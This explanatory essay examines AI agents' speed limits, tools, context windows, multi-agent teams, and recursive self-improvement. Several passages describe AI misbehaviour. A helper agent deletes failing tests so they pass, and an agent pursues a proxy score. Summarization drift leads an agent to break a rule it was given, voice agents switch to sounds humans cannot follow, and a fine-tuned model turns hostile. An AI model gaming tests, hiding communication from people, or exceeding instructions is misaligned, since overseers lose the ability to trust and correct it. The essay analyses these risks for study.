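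Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast runs at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its Fast mode. Er writes for Cerebras, whose chips run Ultrafast, so these are a vendor's comparisons. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras also runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. The first three speeds in the table are calculated from Er's multiples.

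| Model | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 214 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | about 150 | 600 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | close to 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

These multiples compare typing speeds, and they overstate the models' advantage in thinking speed because a model's total includes its written reasoning, while a person's ten bits per second leaves out her silent reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra writes an average of 27,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting. If such a task were to pick one of 16 options, the answer would carry 4 bits. Writing 27,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second would take four and a half minutes, so the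 model would deliver its answer at 0.015 bits per second.

Some models also need more tokens than others. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's score on the same tests but wrote 78,000 tokens per task, so it would have to write almost three times as fast to finish in the same time.

### Reading speed and extra copies

Models read far faster than they write. The research organization Epoch AI sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to several models and timed how long the first word of each reply took to arrive. With about 100,000 tokens already in the prompt, another 10,000 lengthened the wait by 0.07 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the model, which is a reading speed of 180,000 to 560,000 bits per second. A person takes 34 minutes to read 10,000 tokens, or about 8,000 words.

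Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6.1 Sol can take in 850,000 tokens in about 15 seconds. A person would need about 48 hours to read that much. But the test measures only how fast a model can take in text. The prompts were passages from old books, followed by an instruction to answer "OK" without thinking, so a model could pass without using anything it had read.

If the 64 copies of Claude that ported Bun each wrote 54 tokens a second, together they would have produced about 13,800 bits per second. But one copy would still need three minutes to write a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, or 13 seconds at Ultrafast speed.

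### What still has to happen in order

A model can process a whole prompt in parallel because all the text already exists, but it has to write its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and the newsletter article *Cerebras* identifies this as the bottleneck. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of parameters per token and its memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, it can write a single answer at no more than 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The company Cerebras makes very large chips so that each can hold more of a faster kind of memory.

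Speculative decoding relaxes the limit a little. A small model drafts several tokens, then the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have generated. This helps most when the next few words are easy to predict.

A transformer, the usual design for language models, also has a fixed number of sequential steps in each pass, because it applies the same number of layers one after another whether the question is easy or hard. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that for many important problems, a wider network or more processors won't make up for too few sequential steps.

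A problem is parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm). Adding a thousand numbers is parallel, because enough helpers can do it in ten rounds. A problem is inherently serial if no such network exists.

One example is Rule 110, a pattern that grows row by row on a grid of black and white cells. Each cell's color depends on three cells in the row above, and eight rules cover every case. A thousand processors can fill in a thousand cells of one row at once, but nobody knows a general way to find row 1,000 without working through the rows before it.

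A transformer can take more steps by writing out its reasoning, because each new pass starts from what it has already written. Diffusion models refine a whole output over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that even unlimited rounds don't let them solve inherently serial problems if each round uses a network of fixed depth.

The argument depends on an unproven but widely held belief in computer science that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that the argument concerns the hardest cases. Most instances in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Their claim that mathematical question answering is inherently serial can therefore hold even if many individual questions are easy to split into parts that can be solved in parallel.

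Tools can carry out some of the steps a model would otherwise have to do itself. If the model writes a ten-line program for Rule 110, an ordinary processor can compute row 1,000 in a fraction of a second, because it carries out billions of steps a second in order. The model has to do the steps itself only when it can't write a rule for them in advance, as in a negotiation where each move depends on judging the last reply.

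Agents also have to wait for tools, as the one that reviewed business accounts did. *Speculative Actions* (2025) treats questions to people as another kind of call, often with even longer waits.

### A timeline for one task

Suppose an agent takes 40 turns on a task. In each turn, it writes 1,000 tokens, calls a tool and reads a 2,000-token result. In tests of office work, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The reading times below are Epoch AI's for GPT-5.6 Sol. They include a delay of about 0.6 seconds before each reply, regardless of prompt length.

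Tool calls vary a lot in how long they take. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,921 recorded runs of command-line agents and found that 17 percent of calls took up 97 percent of the tool time. The example therefore has 7 slow calls, such as running a large set of tests, and 33 quick ones.

| Part of the task | Seconds | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including reasoning | 800 | 40,000 tokens at 50 a second |
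| Slow tool calls | 630 | 7 calls of 90 seconds |
| Quick tool calls | 20 | 33 calls of 0.6 seconds |
| Delay before each reply | 24 | 40 replies, 0.6 seconds each |
| Reading the results | 1 | 80,000 tokens |
| Total | 1,475 | about 25 minutes |

Tools take 44 percent of the time here, within the range of 35 to 61 percent that *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) quotes from earlier measurements. The next table shows the effects that different improvements would have.

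| Change | Total seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Instant reading | 1,474 | 1.0 |
| Slow tools twice as fast | 1,160 | 1.3 |
| A third as many tokens for the same work | 942 | 1.6 |
| Instant tools | 825 | 1.8 |
| Writing 14 times as fast | 732 | 2.0 |
| Writing 14 times as fast and slow tools twice as fast | 417 | 3.5 |

Faster writing helps most at first. After the first speedup, tools take 89 percent of the time, and doubling the agent's writing speed again would save only 29 seconds, while halving the time spent on slow tool calls would save 315 seconds.

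The agent differs most from a person in reading speed. It reads the 80,000 tokens in almost no time, while a person would need more than four hours. If the agent also has to ask a person one question and wait ten minutes for the answer, writing 14 times as fast makes the whole task only 1.6 times as fast.

### Doing several things while waiting

Tool calls that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. If three searches take 2, 3 and 10 seconds, running them together takes 10 seconds instead of 15.

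When the next call depends on the last result, software can guess what that call will be. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) describes tool-call speculation, in which the system starts a likely call before the agent asks for it. If the agent then makes exactly that call, the result is ready or already on its way; otherwise, the system discards it. A wrong guess must do no harm, so the method suits looking up a flight but not booking one.

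*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) reports time savings of at least 10 percent per turn. The savings depend on how slow the tools are, how often the system guesses tool calls correctly and how long the model takes to write.

Guessing a tool call early saves less time when the model writes faster. If the call starts when the agent begins writing its request, the head start lasts only as long as the writing. In the example above, this saves up to 20 seconds of a 90-second test at 50 tokens a second, but only 1.4 seconds at 700. Guessing several calls ahead gives a longer head start, but all the guesses usually have to be right. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor got the next call right 20.9 percent of the time and a sequence of five right only 1.2 percent of the time.

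Their own system, AOSpec, predicts a slow call that the agent will probably make later, without having to guess the whole sequence, and runs it early in a separate copy of the computer's files. It uses the result if the agent does make that call and the real files still match the ones the copy started from. While a call is running, AOSpec also guesses what it will return, so that the agent can carry on provisionally. A wrong guess wastes computing but can't change the agent's answer, because AOSpec keeps only exact matches.

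Chen and colleagues report that AOSpec cut total time by an average of 11.8 percent at 50 tokens a second and 32.5 percent at 1,000. The larger saving makes a task about 1.5 times as fast. At 100 tokens a second, the median task fell from 229 to 204 seconds, and the threshold for the slowest 1 percent fell from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. These gains were measured by replaying recorded runs, so a live system might do worse. AOSpec also ran up to eight copies of the files at once, and the extra work costs money.

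*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* describes a method that accepts several guessed steps together, without the large model confirming each one. It cut time by 18.6 percent on a set of telecom tasks with no loss in score. But the method is approximate, so on other tasks the agent could take a step that the large model would have rejected.

### The context window as a kind of working memory

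The closest thing a language model has to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Epoch AI lists a maximum of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude models. A million tokens is about 800,000 words. A person's working memory holds only three to five chunks, but the person can already use all of them, whereas a model may fail to use much of the text in its window.

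*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. GPT-5 could find a single phrase in a long, unrelated text. It scored 44 percent on a second test, which required classifying nearly every entry in a list of 131,000 tokens and combining the results. On a third test, which required finding all the pairs of entries that met a condition, it scored 0.1 out of 100, although the list had only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window.

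A model's performance depends more on how much of the text it must connect to answer a question than on the length of the text. A question that compares every pair of entries in a list of 500 involves 124,750 pairs, while finding one phrase only requires picking out a single entry. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may do better at these lengths.

One remedy is to summarize the text whenever the window fills up, which developers call compaction. Another is to keep the text in a file and look up parts of it, much as a person uses notes. Zhang and colleagues propose a third, the recursive language model. The model starts with only the length of the text and a short sample. It then writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, gives each piece, with a question, to another copy of the model or to a smaller one, and stores the answers outside the window. In the deeper versions,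 those models can divide their pieces in the same way.

| Method, with GPT-5 giving the final answer | Questions about 1,000 documents | Classifying a long list | Finding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the window | 0 (too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Text in a file, with a coding agent | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive calls, three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

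Summaries work when most of the text is irrelevant. They fail on questions about pairs of entries because any entry might matter when compared with another, and the summary may already have dropped it. The comparison favors the recursive system a little, since its helpers ran on GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-nano, a very small and weaker model, wrote the summaries. The test of pairs also had only 20 questions. Still, the rise from 0.1 to 76 is too large to be chance, and it came mostly from the software around the main model.

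Filling a large window takes more computation and time, even when the model uses the text well. In the traditional design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice as much text means four times as many comparisons. Epoch AI found that another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol at a length of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the added time stayed at 0.13 seconds, which suggests that Anthropic has changed the design to avoid most of those comparisons.

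Providers also charge for the same text again at every turn, though at a discount. At the prices Epoch AI quotes for Claude Opus 5, keeping 100,000 tokens in the context window costs 5 cents per request, and keeping 900,000 costs 45 cents. Over 40 turns, that is $2 or $18. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compacts its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the window is almost four times that size.

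### When groups of agents help

Dividing work among several agents gives each one less to read, but they have to coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total token budget as a single agent.

The teams worked in four ways. In independent teams, the agents did not communicate, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. This table gives the average success rate for one agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

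| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines what they find. In the game Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. When a team of agents split this task, one handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third had useful work to do. The messages they sent each other used up tokens that the agents needed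 for planning.

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, so whether a team helps depends almost entirely on the task. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. This grows a little more slowly than the number of pairs in Brooks's account of human teams. But the formula comes from averages over teams of up to four that were organized in different ways, so the figures for larger teams are extrapolations.

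Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized ones 4.4-fold. These numbers measure the extra work caused by errors, as estimated from records of the runs. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53 percent for single agents to 63 percent for independent teams, a factor of about 1.2.

They suggest using one agent wherever it already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because a team then has little left to improve. This rule of thumb is useful, but its statistical support is weak. The effect behind it was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. The rule also failed on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63 percent of the time but debating teams still did slightly better.

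The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit what it shows. Each trial had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning to share, less than a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra now writes per task. People often add agents to spend more tokens and finish sooner, and the study doesn't test whether that works.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) allowed total token use to grow with team size. On application-building tasks, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination used more of them. Total use rose throughout, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall. The per-agent figure doesn't show which team size produced the best software.

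AI agents should need almost no time for some of the coordination that slows people down. Brooks allowed a month to train a newcomer to a software project. By Epoch AI's measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol can read a 100,000-token record of a project in about two seconds, though it may not use all of it well. Two agents also don't have to talk at a human pace. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds. No human listener could follow these sounds, so a person would have needed a translation to check what the agents had agreed.

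## Whether an AI could gain more from tools than people do

The argument that an AI could gain more from tools than people have gained depends on three premises about people and one about machines. The evidence supports all four fairly well, but each has an exception that limits what can be concluded from it.

### The premises about people

Premise 1 is that a person's core reasoner is slow and handles one demanding task at a time. A director can order the sale of a plant in four words, but she needs much longer to find out whether the sale is wise. Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about how fast people take in and judge evidence. It then matters little whether the right figure is 10 or 40 bits per second.

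Premise 2 is that nobody can raise this speed by much. Experts are only an apparent counterexample, because their speed doesn't carry over to other fields. The premise is true of the methods people have now, but it may not stay true. Future changes to the brain, such as Serruya's extra circuits, could raise the speed and remove the contrast with AI.

Premise 3 is that tools, notation and organizations only partly overcome the limit of human processing speed. Sumner's port of Bun is the best case against this premise, but he started with a program and tests that already specified nearly everything he wanted.

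A broader objection to premise 3 is that people can now use AI agents as tools. If an AI gains a great deal from a fast simulator, a person can ask the AI to run it and get the same gain. This is right about output, but it is the AI that reads the results and chooses the next step. The person gets the full benefit only if the AI has understood what she wants and she accepts its work with little checking.

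### One simulator, two users

Premise 4 is that an AI's core reasoner does not have the human limit on processing speed. It has its own limits, such as writing one token at a time, but engineers can make it write faster with better chips and run more copies.

The AI's speed advantage also varies widely by task. A model writes about forty times as fast as a typist and reads roughly 9,000 to 28,000 times as fast as a person, but it may take as long as a person to make a hard judgment. How much it gains from a tool depends on whether the tool leaves it to read, write or judge.

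Suppose an engineer wants a lighter bracket and uses a simulator that tests each design and returns a 500-word report. She takes about two minutes to read the report and two more to choose the next design. An AI reads it almost instantly and chooses the next design by writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, which takes about 21 seconds, including the delay before it starts.

| Simulator's time per design | Designs a person tests in eight hours | Designs an AI tests in eight hours |
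|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 94 | 357 |
| 1 second | 117 | 1,333 |

With the slow simulator, the person and the AI test almost the same number of designs. Cutting the simulator's run time from an hour to a second lets the person test 16 times as many and the AI 168 times as many. Both get the same improvement to the tool and neither core reasoner changes, so the argument's conclusion holds in this case.

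If an engineer can say in advance what makes a bracket good, she can write a program that tries a thousand designs and keeps the lightest one that doesn't break, and she will be as fast as the AI. The AI has an advantage when someone has to interpret each result before choosing the next step, for example because the bracket bent in a way nobody expected.

Toolmakers have also had little reason to build for users faster than people. Cutting the simulator's time from one second to a tenth of a second would save the engineer less than half a percent of her time. It would save the AI 4 percent, or 30 percent if the AI wrote 14 times as fast. There may be many improvements of this kind that nobody has made because no person would notice them.

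### Tools an AI writes for itself

An AI can also make tools as it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra could write and run code in PRO-LONG, a harness (the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions).

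The AI wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict where moving patrols would go. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

A human programmer could do the same but seldom would for a short game. If a tool saves ten seconds a move, it takes 360 moves to make up for an hour spent writing it, but only six to make up for a minute. An AI can therefore write tools for jobs too small to be worth a programmer's time, although a tool saves the AI less time on tasks it already does quickly.

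ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools together and don't show how much the tools added.

### Copies that start with the same knowledge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways for a mind to surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing thinker or group. Bostrom expects it to do best on problems that can be divided into parts.

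Today's agents have a small advantage in both speed and number, because they read quickly and an operator can run many copies. Copies of one model also have an advantage over a newly assembled human team because they all start with the same training.

Copies of an AI also start with the same blind spots. If three reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. Three copies that overlook the same kinds of fault might together still miss one in ten. Whatever a copy learns during a task also stays in its own context window until it is saved elsewhere. Using copies therefore reduces the effort of training newcomers much more than the effort of checking work.

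### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize also ran Astra in two harnesses without tools like those in PRO-LONG. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. Scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with human testers.

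| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is similar when both harnesses use maximum effort, with Astra scoring 62.7 in the Standard harness and 98.6 in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both, Astra was about 3.7 times as fast in the adapter and used about half as many tokens. In these games, keeping track of what it had already worked out helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

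OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and compact its history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. This left the model with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

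Both results show that the same core reasoner can perform very differently in different surroundings, but they are weaker evidence about tools. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes it. Part of the gain comes from restoring that reasoning, much as a chess player would improve if she stopped forgetting her plan after every move.

The comparison also doesn't show that AI gains more than people do, because nobody measured how much people improve with an equivalent change. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The score of 99.9 percent also can't be compared directly with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol got in the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage made that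 comparison without explaining the difference.

### Keeping the same goals while gaining ability

The difference between changing a core reasoner and changing its tools also matters for preserving an AI's goals. An agent usually has a reason to keep its current goals, because if they change, it will stop working toward them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Before rewriting or retraining itself, an AI with this concern would have to consider whether the result would still share its goals.

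An AI would have reason to be cautious about changing its own core, because a narrow change can alter its behavior much more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code.

Giving a model a compiler or a database does not change its weights, the numbers set by training. An AI that was wary of changing its goals could therefore become much more capable by building better tools, without the risk of rewriting itself. This weakens the hope that such wariness would limit an AI's abilities. Testing the model without its tools could also badly underestimate what the whole system can do.

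The objection is that a system's goals can change even if the model at its core doesn't. Suppose an agent is told to save money but never to cancel anyone's insurance, and it summarizes its history ten times during a long job. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the insurance rule, the rule has about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. If the rule is lost, the agent may cancel someone's policy even though its weights never changed.

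Delegation can have the same effect. An agent that wants a working program might tell a helper to make the tests pass, and the helper might delete the tests that fail. An agent might also write a program to score its progress and then pursue the score, even when the score is a poor measure of what the agent wanted.

Changes to an AI's notes, instructions or helpers are arguably easier to undo than retraining. A core reasoner that still has its original goals can reread its instructions, correct its notes and dismiss a helper, but one that has retrained itself to pursue different goals no longer has a reason to fix the mistake. Even with its original goals, though, an AI can correct its notes only if it notices that something is wrong, and it may have nothing to compare them with if they are its only record of its past.

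A deeper problem is that the argument assumes the core has definite goals. A language model gets many of its goals from the instructions in its context window, and one model can serve two companies with opposite aims. To the extent that this is true, changing the model's memory or prompt changes its goals directly, and the tool-based route is only as safe as the text it relies on.

### What a faster core reasoner can't speed up

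To a mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours, a cup dropped from one meter would seem to take 75 minutes to reach the floor, but it would land no sooner. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would still need 200 minutes for ten generations, and a study that follows patients for five years would still take five years. A fast reasoner can plan better experiments and run more of them side by side. It can replace an experiment with a simulation only where people already understand the process well enough to simulate it.

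Computing power limits AI research because researchers have to test ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. A researcher who thought ten times as fast but had the same chips would soon be planning experiments faster than the chips could run them.

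Better algorithms may need more computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Getting more compute depends partly on other people's consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

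Waiting for human approval also causes delay, though people can choose not to require it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Software screens each action before the agent carries it out. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

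If each flagged transcript ran to 10,000 words, reading them all would take about 1,750 people working full time. Anthropic avoids this by having software do nearly all the checking. Human code review is an exception, and Anthropic has described it as a bottleneck. Removing people from code review would speed it up but also remove a safeguard.

An AI may run out of good ideas before it runs out of time to test them. In the bracket example, if each design were a random guess and quality followed a bell curve, the best of 117 designs would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,333 about 3.3. Eleven times as many trials would put the best result about 30 percent further above average. An AI that learns from each test should do better than random guessing, but it will still find the easy improvements first. Aenugu suggests that fast search may also give it less reason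 to look for better abstractions.

Some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Other improvements take time to have any effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between a gain in an AI's ability and the faster research that results, along with the growing difficulty of each further improvement. A long delay slows this feedback even when the gain is large.

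### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Yudkowsky and Hanson, who disagreed about Engelbart, also disagree about what happens when AI improves AI. Yudkowsky expects that an AI that rewrites its own reasoning will get better at making further improvements, so a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects progress to come, as it usually has, from many small innovations that spread between organizations through copying and trade.

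Both positions suggest limits on what an AI could gain by improving only its tools. If Yudkowsky is right, such an AI would leave the most important part of the work unchanged. But an AI's tools may do more of the thinking than Engelbart's did, since they include programs it writes and copies of itself. If Hanson is right, rivals can copy or buy good tools, so a lead based on them wouldn't last. People could also use many of these tools.

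Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback. In their model, AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable. They ask whether this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. It does so if

(return to research) × (growth in research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

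The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning they need a third as much computing power for the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the estimate sets the return to research at 1. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

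The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

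At 9 percent per point, the product in the formula is about 0.56. It works much like Yudkowsky's k, so a burst of progress would eventually fade without more people or chips. But if outside inputs kept growing, this feedback would in the long run make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as those inputs alone would.

The result depends heavily on rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year, not threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the gain per point has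 been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

AI might get much better only at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that calls for broad judgment. The feedback in this model also comes from new and better-trained AI systems rather than from tools, so an AI that didn't change its core would get only part of the acceleration.

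### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads," meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The rating comes from the company's automation index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The share was under 1 percent in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 percent in March. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the work but isn't fully autonomous in any of it.

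Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month as the index, says the company's internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. It describes the model as "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

Both can be true. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the overall speedup would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, by Amdahl's law. To double the pace, Claude would also have to make the work it collaborates on about 1.6 times as fast, assuming that shares of work match shares of time and that nobody has to wait for chips. The rise from 1 to 26 percent also doesn't measure what tools add to an unchanged model, because Anthropic released several stronger models in those months. Anthropic notes that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent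 of published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them 15 months later.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic says this outside testing agreed with its own finding. In November, METR followed with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had access to confidential information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very uncertain about it.
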